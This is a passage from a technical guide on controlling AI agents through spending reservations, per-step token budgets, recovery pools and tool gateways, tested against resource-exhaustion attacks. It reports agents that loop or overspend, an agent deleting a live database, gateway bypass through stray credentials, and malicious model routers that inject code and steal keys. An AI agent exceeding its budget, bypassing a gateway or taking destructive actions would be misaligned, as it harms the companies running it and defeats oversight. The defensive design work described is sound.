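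## How do budgets limit the damage, and how can work resume?

A budget caps an agent's total spending, so it can stop loops that a call fingerprint or a failure counter would miss, such as an attack in which every call is different. The cap holds only if the gateway sets money aside before each call. After the budget stops an agent, work can resume from a small separate reserve, as long as something other than the agent checks what has already happened.

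### Alerts, late checks and reservations

Companies use the word "budget" for three different controls:

| Control | When it acts | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | When recorded spending passes a threshold | Nothing, unless a person responds |
| Check after spending | When the cost of a call is known | Later calls |
| Budget reservation | Before a call runs | The call itself |

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes the first two. An alerts-only budget sends warnings, while a spend cap also pauses a service, such as the company's Gemini models, once estimated costs pass the cap. Spending can still exceed the cap because cost estimates arrive late and requests already in progress finish. The customer pays for the excess, so Google Cloud suggests setting the cap slightly below the most the customer is willing to spend. The margin needed depends on how fast the agent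 can spend, and the runaway accounting agent spent over $800 a minute.

Checking after every call is much faster, but it still lets through the call that exceeds the limit. *Agent Contracts* (2026) reports a run in which an agent with a 40,000-token budget had used 56,000 tokens by the time the software stopped it.

With a reservation, the gateway first works out the most a call could cost. For a model call, this quote is the price of the input plus the price of the longest output the gateway will allow. The gateway sets that amount aside, runs the call, records the actual cost and releases the rest. Suppose the billing agent has a cap of $100 and has already spent $90:

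| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the first call | $90 | $0 | $10 |
| The gateway reserves $8 for the call | $90 | $8 | $2 |
| The call costs $5 | $95 | $0 | $5 |
| The gateway refuses a second call quoted at $8 | $95 | $0 | $5 |

The last three columns always add up to $100. A check after spending would have allowed the second call, because $95 is under the cap, and the total could have reached $103. The refusal may have been unnecessary, since the second call might also have cost only $5, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

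In *Token Budgets*, Khan, who also compiled the catalogue of overruns, compared a reservation system with five existing controls on the same retry loop. Three limited steps or turns, and two tracked dollars but checked them after each call. With a two-cent cap, all five allowed overspending in 30 of 30 runs, and the reservation system never did. In another test with a smaller cap, step limits did especially badly because they count calls regardless of cost, and spending reached as much as 14 times the cap.

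Khan had turned off the model's usual randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and amount to little more than one observation per control. Another 160 runs with varying randomness are better evidence, and the reservation system didn't overspend in any of them. A four-line Python counter that used the same estimates did equally well with a single agent, so a company can get most of the benefit without special software.

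### Two sub-agents with ten dollars left

A reservation can fail if the gateway checks the balance and sets the money aside in two separate steps. Suppose $90 of the $100 has been spent and two sub-agents share the rest. If both request an $8 call at the same moment, the gateway may check the balance for each before setting money aside for either. It finds $10 both times and allows both calls, which brings the total to $106. With ten sub-agents, the total could reach $170.

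Two solutions are common. The gateway can lock the balance while it checks it and reserves money for a call, so the second sub-agent has only $2 available. Or the parent agent can divide the $10 between the two sub-agents in advance, but if each gets $5, neither can make an $8 call.

Khan tested both solutions with three sub-agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the software estimated it at 31. The table uses the same tiny unit:

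| Setup | Cap | Sub-agents allowed to run | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A second locked version, written in a different programming language, also let one sub-agent run and never overspent. These runs had no randomness either, so they show that the race can happen but not how often it happens in practice.

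The safe setups prevented overspending partly by refusing useful work. The locked counter refused the second sub-agent because two estimates of 31 add up to 62, which was over the budget, although the two actual calls would have cost only 46. If the gateway had made the second sub-agent wait until the first call finished, 37 would have been left, which was enough for the second call.

Khan's own system divides the budget and uses the programming language Rust to prevent unsafe handling of it. Code that copies a budget, or uses it again after handing it on, doesn't compile and so can't run. A lock works just as well, but only if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere it's needed.

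The arithmetic of dividing a budget also needs checking. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, a parent agent's budget shrinks by the amount it gives a child agent. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $10 could "give" a child −$50 and end up with $60. That version also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. The developers fixed both bugs in the next release.

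Running several copies of a gateway can reintroduce the race condition, because a lock inside one copy doesn't affect the others. Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that no design can fully avoid a trade-off between guaranteeing the cap and leaving two copies that have lost contact free to spend the same unassigned dollar. To guarantee the cap, each copy needs its own share of the budget in advance, and the other copies can't spend an idle copy's share until contact returns.

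### What cautious estimates cost

A reservation protects the cap only if the quote is at least as high as the real cost, so developers estimate high. Khan's default method typically reserved four to six times what calls actually cost. There are tighter methods:

| Estimate based on | Amount reserved, relative to actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of the text, with a safety margin | 6.2× on average, 2.5× at the median | Negligible |
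| The same, adjusted as the agent works | 2.1× at the median | Negligible |
| An exact token count from the provider | About 1.0× to 1.1× | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

The gateway releases the unused part of the money it reserves after each call, so reserving too much affects a single agent mainly near the end of its budget. In a trial with a real agent framework and a five-cent cap, the software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, leaving almost a cent unspent. The effect is larger when many agents run at once, because each ties up several times what it needs. It also matters when a company pays its provider in advance.

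Hidden reasoning is harder to estimate. Many models produce reasoning tokens that the user pays for but never sees. Khan estimates these at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer and warns that the usual output limit may not cover them. The best remedy is a separate limit on reasoning, which some providers enforce themselves. At $15 per million tokens, for example, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents to the quote. Without such a limit, the gateway has to reserve enough money for the worst case, and Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

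The gateway also relies on the provider's report of what each call used. If someone cancels a response halfway through, the final usage record may never arrive. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions overspent, by an average of 14% of the cap. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session overspent, by an average of 138%. Checking the records against the real bill after every three calls cut that average to 23%, but this doesn't work if the bill takes a day to arrive.

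### One budget for each step

A single cap for a whole task has a practical drawback. If a loop in the first step uses up the budget, nothing is left for the others. *Bounded Autonomy*, from November 2026, describes a system that gives each step its own token budget. The company's software, called the host, manages the task and includes a gateway for both model and tool calls. It works like this:

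1. **Fix the task graph.** Before the agent starts, the host loads a list of steps, the order they must follow and the tools each may use. The agent can plan freely within a step but can't add steps.
2. **Give the step a budget.** When a step's turn comes, the host grants it tokens once. Retrying, restarting or renaming the step doesn't bring a second grant.
3. **Reserve.** Before each model call, the gateway sets aside the most tokens the call could use.
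4. **Dispatch.** The gateway records that it is sending the call, then sends it. If the reply gets lost, the record shows that the call may have run.
5. **Settle.** The gateway records the tokens actually used, even if the call failed, and returns the rest to the step's budget.
6. **Release.** The gateway checks the result and any side effects before it lets the agent read the result.
7. **Verify the step.** The host checks the company's own records to see whether the step is complete. The agent's claim that it has finished doesn't count.

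After a normal step, the host replaces the conversation with a short set of facts for the next step, so an oversized tool result doesn't keep adding to the cost of later steps.

The host sets each budget using recorded runs without attacks, aiming for an amount that would cover about 95% of tasks. If the first call's quote is larger, the host uses the quote instead. In either case, it adds 2%.

For the billing agent, the steps might be to confirm the duplicate payment, refund it and email the customer. Suppose the whole task has a cap of 100,000 tokens and each step gets 25,000. The first step used 12,000, and the agent has just sent the first model call of the refund step:

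| Where the tokens are | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Already used | 12,000 |
| Reserved for the current call | 9,000 |
| Left in the refund step's budget | 16,000 |
| Not yet granted to any step | 53,000 |
| Recovery pool | 10,000 |
| Total | 100,000 |

The recovery pool provides tokens for further work on a step that has stopped because it used up its budget, got stuck in a loop or met a temporary fault. In the tests, the pool held 10% of the cap and allowed at most three attempts for the whole task. Successful attempts also count toward the limit, and nothing refills the pool. If each failure added tokens, an attacker could increase the budget by causing errors.

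For each attempt, the host builds a new conversation from facts it has verified and leaves out results that the gateway withheld. The agent continues from the steps it has already completed.

If someone lifts one of Google's spend caps to restart a service, the cap doesn't trigger again that month unless they also raise its amount. A hurried employee who lifts it during a runaway loop could therefore remove the only limit.

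### Checking an unknown outcome before a retry

If the refund step stops just after `issue_refund` times out, the host has to find out what happened before a recovery attempt can repeat the call:

| What the payment system's records show | What the host does |
|---|---|
| The refund never ran | Allows a retry with the original permissions |
| The refund succeeded | Keeps it and doesn't repeat it |
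| The outcome is still unclear | Doesn't allow a retry |

Zhu and Wang describe how a timeout can lead to overspending even when the parent agent divides the budget correctly. In a billing version of their example, a parent has $400 for refunds and gives $200 to each of two sub-agents. The second sub-agent issues its refund. The first requests a refund too, but the reply gets lost. The parent assumes that the request failed and reassigns the $200 to the second sub-agent, which issues another refund. Then the first refund goes through, so the agents have spent $600 from a $400 budget.

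Zhu and Wang keep the money reserved until there is proof of what happened, because a longer timeout wouldn't solve this. A receipt settles the reservation. They release it only if the payment system confirms that it never accepted the request and guarantees that it won't accept it later. Blocking the request isn't enough, because the system may already have accepted it. If no proof arrives, the $200 stays unavailable.

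*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar approach in a system for running agents. The system releases a reservation if it can certify that the work never started, and charges the full amount if the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement. Both designs may leave some of a budget unused, which is usually a much smaller problem than paying twice.

### How well it worked under attack

*Bounded Autonomy* tested the system on 127 customer-service tasks in areas such as airlines, retail and banking. The comparison agent had the same task graph but no step budgets, verification, gateway controls or recovery. Without an attack, the protections added little overhead. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76% of the tasks and used almost the same number of tokens.

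The attacks were forms of the resource-exhaustion attacks described earlier. These are the results for Qwen at the highest intensity of each:

| Attack | Tokens, undefended | Tokens, defended | Reduction | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One oversized tool result (512 KiB) | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | – | 3 points lower |
| Up to four long messages that stay in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
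| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

The defence works best against oversized results. Part of that gain probably comes from the gateway's limit on result size, a much simpler control than the rest of the system, but the study didn't test the limit separately.

The agent used fewer tokens than with persistent context, but it also completed fewer tasks. A company that cares most about finishing the work might prefer to pay for the extra 62,000 tokens, which would cost less than 20 cents at $3 per million.

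The reduction for false timeouts was small because four errors raised the undefended agent's use by only about 22% over its normal level. We can't learn much about serious retry loops from this result. An attacker who controls a tool could return an error every time. The step budget should still cap such a loop, but these tests didn't measure one.

The researchers also didn't test the hardest part of recovery, which is handling a call that succeeded but appeared to time out. They intercepted each call that received a false timeout before it reached the tool, so repeating it was always safe. A test of the harder case would need to count duplicate refunds.

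Recovery made a large difference to the number of tasks completed. These figures combine all intensities of each attack, again with Qwen:

| Attack | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Share of recovery pool used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Oversized results | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| Persistent context | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Without recovery, the budgets and other checks would have stopped most of the work along with the attacks. That would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the company. Even with recovery, the agent failed to complete 41% of the steps that entered recovery after false timeouts.

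Results were similar with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Token use fell by about 74% for the largest tool result and by much less for the other two attacks. The defended agent completed fewer tasks than the undefended one at the highest intensities.

### What the host must know in advance

This system needs a lot of preparation. Before the agent starts, the host must have:

- a list of the steps and the order in which they can happen
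- a test for whether each step is complete, based on records the agent can't fake
- enough successful runs to estimate a normal budget
- reliable token counts and output limits for the model

This is realistic for a duplicate refund because the steps rarely change, the payment system records the result, and the company handles many similar cases. The researchers used 354 training tasks and made separate estimates for each model and type of work, so a company that changes models would need new estimates.

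Open-ended work is much harder to prepare for. An agent investigating why a program is slow can't list its steps in advance, because each finding determines what it should check next, and its token use is also hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 coding problems and ran each problem four times. On average, the most expensive run of a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

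Asking a model to estimate its own token use doesn't help much. The tested models' predictions correlated weakly to moderately with their actual use (0.39 at best), and all the models underestimated it. Human judgments of difficulty weren't reliable either. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models date from 2025 or so, and newer ones may be better at predicting their own use.

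A trial run gives a better estimate of a task's cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that one run costing 11 cents could predict the cost of the same coding task with other instructions and settings. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. A trial run suits a task the company will repeat, but for a one-off investigation, it may be most of the work.

Open-ended work can still have a simple cap on the whole task, because such a cap doesn't need a list of steps. The cap may also interrupt useful work less than a developer would fear. Bai and colleagues found that success stopped improving at moderate cost, and that the most expensive runs often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. A company could release the budget in stages and have a person review the agent's progress before each new amount. The reviewer would replace the completion test, which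 nobody can write in advance for this kind of work.

### Budgets for refunds and deletions

A token budget doesn't limit the harm that tools can do. If the model use for each $200 refund costs one cent, a $10 model budget would allow 1,000 refunds, or $200,000. A company needs a separate budget for each kind of harm it wants to limit. Zhu and Wang treat a budget as a list of amounts, which can include money, paid calls, changes to records and disclosures of information. An agent can't use what is left of one amount to exceed another unless someone has authorised an exchange rate between them.

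A daily budget for the billing agent might look like this:

| Resource | Daily budget | What the gateway reserves before a call |
|---|---:|---|
| Model use | $10 | The highest possible price of the call |
| Refunds | $1,000 | The amount of the refund |
| Deleted records | 5 | The most records the call could delete |
| Emails | 50 | The number of recipients |

A loop of $200 refunds would stop after five. A smaller budget for each invoice would stop it sooner and also catch an agent that splits a forbidden refund into smaller ones. A gateway that handles only tool calls can enforce every line except the first.

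These budgets work alongside idempotency keys. Two refunds with different keys can both go through, and only the budget limits their total. If a customer returns a mistaken refund, the gateway shouldn't quietly add the money back to the agent's budget. Zhu and Wang record a reversal as a separate action because the original payment still happened, and a reversal can fail or cost money.

The gateway needs a reliable maximum for how many records a deletion can remove. `delete_record` removes one record, so the gateway reserves one. But a command to delete every inactive customer might remove three or 3,000. Counting the matches first helps, though the number could change before the deletion runs. A safer tool accepts a maximum and deletes nothing if more records match. Zhu and Wang's guarantee doesn't cover calls whose maximum nobody can enforce, so the gateway should refuse those calls or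 send them to a person.

What a budget counts also matters. The PocketOS agent deleted a whole database with one command, which would have used only one call of a budget that counted calls. If the command had gone through a gateway, a budget of zero deletions for live databases would have blocked it.

Zhu and Wang checked their design with mathematical proofs, automated searches through possible sequences of events, and deliberate crashes of a small two-process test system. The budget held in every failure they tried, including lost replies and late completions. They haven't tested it with a working agent or a real payment system, where the hardest requirement may be getting proof from the outside service that a request never ran.

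## What gets past a gateway that works as designed?

A gateway can apply every rule correctly and still miss calls that never reach it, permitted calls that nobody can undo, and totals that build up across several agents. Other layers, mainly the network and the services behind the tools, have to cover these gaps. The gateway also adds risks because it holds valuable credentials and the agents' work depends on it.

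### Calls that take another route

An agent that has a shell and finds a stray token can bypass the gateway, as the one at PocketOS could have done. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent, has three ways to close such routes:

- **A configuration check.** A program scans the agent's settings and reports a failure if the agent has built-in shell, file or web tools that overlap with the gateway's.
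- **A locked network.** The agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and it can't reach the host machine's files.
- **A credential broker.** Secrets exist only on the gateway. The agent refers to a key by a placeholder name, and the gateway fills in the real key after it has approved the call.

*aiAuthZ* ranks the broker as the strongest option, but if the network is open, the agent could still use a stray copy of a key. The locked network prevents this, so the two work best together.

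Many developers instead wrap each tool in code that queries the gateway first. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that a single unwrapped tool bypasses every check. A program that inspects the code can find some of these omissions, but it misses calls determined at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries. Operating system restrictions apply even when a developer forgets to wrap a tool. They can block all of a tool's network traffic except to its own machine, though that restriction doesn't cover files or shared memory. *Stop Means Stop* recommends relying on wrappers only where the operating system can't enforce the limit.

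Designers can also overlook paths in their own systems. *Governed MCP* first claimed that its gateway checked all 123 paths by which an agent could act. A later version withdrew the claim and disclosed six unchecked paths to the operating system.

If an agent can still get around the gateway, narrow credentials limit the harm. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for systems in which agents delegate to each other, keeps each service's own permission checks and adds the gateway to them. The billing agent's payment key might allow only refunds of up to $200 each. A call that bypassed the gateway would still be subject to that limit, but a loop of $200 refunds would go through unless the payment system also capped the total.

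### Permitted calls that do lasting harm

A tool's name may not reveal how dangerous a call is. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a security design for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It gives the example of a `scale` command, which sets how many copies of a program run. Calling it with zero shuts the program down, so the gateway in this design checks the arguments as well as the tool. But argument rules can't catch every mistake. If the billing agent had permission to delete a customer's old records, it could still pick the wrong one.

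The service behind the tool can make that mistake recoverable by holding deleted records for 30 days and keeping backups that the agent's credential can't delete. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has taken an action with no exact inverse, a better model, prompt or plan can't remove the work of dealing with it. Only changing the tools can, for example by making actions reversible by default or postponing irreversible steps. This conclusion follows from how the paper defines its terms, and a better model could still make fewer such mistakes, but the advice is useful for tool developers. The company's email server could hold each of the billing agent's messages for ten minutes so that an employee has time to cancel it. Every customer would then wait ten minutes longer, and the delay would help only if somebody checked the queue.

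A permitted destination can also belong to an attacker, as in Mandiant's repository test. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* restricts outgoing traffic by domain name, which would have the same weakness if the list of allowed domains included GitHub. The company therefore also needs rules for particular accounts or repositories. A gateway could also attach the company's own credential to the calls that pass through it and reject any credential the agent supplies, so an attacker's token would be useless.

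A gateway that limits an agent to an exact destination can still let the wrong content through. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), which tests ways of controlling MCP tools, found that checking permission for a single call can't detect sensitive text sent as an ordinary argument to an approved recipient. For example, the billing agent is allowed to email the customer on the open case, but the message could contain another customer's invoice. The rule that limits which invoices the agent can read is more reliable here than a filter that has to recognise the other invoice in the email.

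### Limits that add up

Suppose the support and finance departments each run a billing agent behind a separate gateway, and each gateway allows $1,000 in refunds a day. A fraudulent customer who deals with both agents could get $2,000 in one day without either gateway recording anything unusual.

Delegation can create the same problem behind one gateway. In *Bounded Agents*, the gateway narrows authority each time one agent hands work to another, so a sub-agent can't gain a tool its parent lacked. But narrowing rights doesn't by itself limit how much the sub-agents spend together. If a parent may issue $200 refunds and passes that right to five sub-agents, they can pay out $1,000 with one call each. The gateway also has to divide the total among the sub-agents or count their combined spending.

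If refunds pass through several gateways, the payment system is the best place for the limit because every refund ends up there. It could refuse to return more than the customer paid on an invoice, whichever agent or employee asks. It would also count any refund that a colleague had already made by phone.

The combined effect of calls to several services is harder to control. For example, one agent might read private records and pass them to another that sends email. No single service would receive both calls, so the two services' gateways would need to share their logs of what each agent had read.

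### Where each control belongs

For the billing agent, the division of work might look like this:

| Layer | Best placed to | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Recognise a suspicious instruction before making any call | Mistakes in its own judgment |
| Client and host application | Limit turns, set the session ID and ask the employee | Agents in other applications |
| Gateway | Apply rules and budgets across many tools | Other routes, and wishes the employee didn't express |
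| Tool server | Check arguments and pass on idempotency keys | What the agent did with other servers |
| Service, such as the payment system | Cap totals, delay deletions and keep backups | Why anyone made the request |

*MCP-DPT*, by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, examines the placement of defences more systematically. It assigns 49 attacks to six layers: the model provider, the host application, the client, the tool server, the network connection, and the registries and supply chain that provide tools. For each attack, it names a primary layer, where a defence could stop the attack earliest, and a secondary layer as a fallback. For example, a publisher might make a tool malicious after users have approved it. A registry should stop bad tools first, but it can inspect only what the publisher submitted, so the host has to watch what the tool does later.

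Rostamzadeh and colleagues class three gateway and server-management products as isolation defences, which limit the damage from a compromised part without trying to detect malicious intent. The scheme has no separate layer for gateways or for the service behind the tool server, although that service should handle delayed deletion and refund totals.

They then estimated what share of each layer's attacks 13 existing defences could address:

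| Layer | Best coverage by a single defence |
|---|---:|
| Registry and supply chain | 100% |
| Tool server | 50% |
| Network connection | 50% |
| Model provider | 44% |
| Host application | 38% |
| Client | 36% |

Most of the 13 defences cover none of the attacks on the network connection, so the best score makes protection there look stronger than it generally is. The defences also leave gaps around runaway behaviour. None covers resource overload in the host, where an attacker causes excessive or very expensive tool calls, or control-flow hijacking, which includes pushing an agent into an unintended loop.

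These percentages reflect whether a defence is positioned to address an attack, and the researchers didn't test whether it would succeed. The paper is also inconsistent in places. In the text, 12 of the defences have no coverage of the network connection, but in the table two of those have 25%. The supply chain is also described as under-defended despite the 100% score, which belongs to a single product. The study is more useful as a checklist of places to protect than as a measure of how safe each one is.

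### The gateway as a target

A tool gateway signs in to the tool servers on the agent's behalf, as *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes. Someone who took over the billing company's gateway could therefore issue refunds without the agent. The credential broker increases this risk because it keeps keys away from the agent by storing them in one place. Short-lived keys with narrow rights reduce what a thief could do.

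A gateway for model calls is often called a router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router attaches the model provider's credential to each request and handles the whole conversation in readable form, including every tool call and result. It can also change the model's response on the way back. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) contrasts this with prompt injection. The router can replace a harmless response before the agent acts, so a model that resists injection gives no protection. A separate tool gateway would still refuse a forged $5,000 refund, but it could allow a forged $200 refund to the right customer.

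Some routers attack their users. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, bought access to 28 paid routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen routers touched Amazon cloud credentials planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had planted. Two routers used triggers that made the attacks harder to detect.

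Nine of 428 routers is about 2%, but the sample came from resellers and public lists, so it doesn't give a rate for established suppliers or for gateways that companies run themselves. The team also showed how a benign router could become dangerous. It set up poorly secured decoys, which processed about two billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running in an autonomous mode, so a changed command might have run without anyone approving it.

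Trusted software can also be compromised. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source library and proxy that connects applications to many model providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to an outside address.

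The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build system downloaded Trivy without specifying a version. A compromised version ran in the same environment as the rest of the build, where it could read the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, have since begun to separate the build steps and replace the passwords with short-lived credentials.

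The maintainers put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI carried out the quarantine and didn't receive its first report until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. There were probably far fewer affected companies than downloads, since automated systems often install the same package many times.

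Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components. PyPI recommends specifying exact versions and also waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. Waiting that long would have avoided both malicious versions, but urgent security fixes need an exception.

LiteLLM needed such a fix a month later. Its proxy had a flaw that let an outsider query its database without logging in. The security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours after it appeared in a public vulnerability database. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker went directly to the tables that hold access keys, providers' credentials and the proxy's settings. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen keys. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited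 vulnerabilities (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*). CISA has also confirmed attacks on another LiteLLM flaw, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

Clark advises companies to keep such proxies off the open internet. The billing company could also run its model gateway and tool gateway separately, with different credentials, so that a break-in at one wouldn't immediately give an attacker the other's keys.

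### When the gateway stops working

If a gateway can't check a call, it can fail closed, which blocks the call, or fail open, which lets it through unchecked. Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy, has a setting, described in *External Authorization*, that lets the administrator choose what happens when the separate service that makes permission decisions is unavailable. Envoy also counts the requests it lets through after an error under this setting, so a company can find out later how many went unchecked.

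Failing closed can be very disruptive. On 12 June 2025, Google's checkpoint for permissions and usage quotas crashed around the world, and requests to many Google services failed. Ventrata, a company whose online checkout was affected, reproduces Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). A policy update with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and triggered a bug in the checkpoint's software. Google finished switching off the faulty part within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. As the checkpoint's copies restarted there, they all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it, because the software had no randomised backoff to spread the requests out.

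Google made the checkpoint fail open. This is reasonable for a usage quota, because a short period without checks mostly wastes computing time, but it is much riskier for refunds. A looping agent might overload the permission service with its own requests, and a gateway that failed open would then let the rest of those requests through.

*Bounded Agents* takes the opposite approach and refuses an action even when the gateway can't record evidence of it. A company can also choose a different setting for each tool. If its permission service failed, the billing gateway could use a stored copy of the rules to allow `read_invoice` for the open case, while refusing refunds, emails and deletions. If the whole gateway failed and it held the only payment key, refunds would stop regardless of the setting.

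### Do strict gateways stop useful work?

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* found that permissions based closely on a reference solution can block legitimate variations in a call's arguments. For instance, if a company bases its refund rule on recorded calls that never gave a reason, the gateway might reject a correct refund call that includes one. Having an employee review every unusual call avoids these rejections but leads to approval fatigue.

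Shi and colleagues argue more broadly against fixed permissions. They prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever try to break a given set of permissions. This is less of a problem for gateways, because they can refuse a forbidden call without predicting it. Shi and colleagues also raise a more practical objection, that a harmless-looking call can prepare the way for a harmful one. Sequence rules and tainted sessions address this.

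They propose comparing trust with risk before each action:

safety margin = (trust in what the agent has read × trust in its plan) ÷ risk of the action

The system runs the action if the margin is high, asks a person if it is moderate and refuses if it is low. As an invented example, suppose the billing system runs calls with a margin of at least 1.5 and refuses those below 1. It starts with 0.9 for both kinds of trust, and trust in what the agent has read falls to 0.4 when it reads a customer's note:

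| Call | Risk | Margin before the note | Margin after the note |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| `read_invoice` | 0.2 | 4.05, runs | 1.80, runs |
| `issue_refund` | 0.5 | 1.62, runs | 0.72, refused |

The numbers look more precise than they are, because trust is hard to measure. A simple gateway could use two trust levels, one for clean sessions and one for tainted ones.

Risk is easier to estimate if it depends partly on whether someone can undo the action. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) suggests sorting calls into reversible, compensable and irreversible, and requiring special authorisation only for irreversible ones. The billing company could set its limits along these lines:

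| Action | Remedy for a mistake | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a record that stays recoverable for 30 days | Restore it | Five a day without approval |
| Refund a duplicate payment | Ask for the money back | One per payment, up to $200 |
| Delete a record permanently | None, unless a separate backup exists | Approval every time |

The gateway needs reliable information to apply such limits. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that MCP's hints don't state how to reverse a call, who can restore the data, what that would cost or how long it remains possible. The paper proposes a shared format in which tools declare these facts. A declaration can be wrong, so the company should test it by deleting a dummy record and trying to restore it.

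*POLAR* (2026) scores reversibility from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse gets full weight, one that can only be compensated for gets partial weight, and one with effects outside the system scores zero. *Can You Undo It?* reports that POLAR rejects calls that score below a threshold. If the billing company classed every email as an outside effect, its agent could never send one under this rule. The score would be more useful for choosing between a delay, a spending limit and human approval.

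Whether an action can be undone is also a poor guide to whether it risks a leak. Reading an invoice changes nothing, but if its contents reach an attacker, the leak can't be undone, so the limit on which customers' invoices the agent may read should stay strict.
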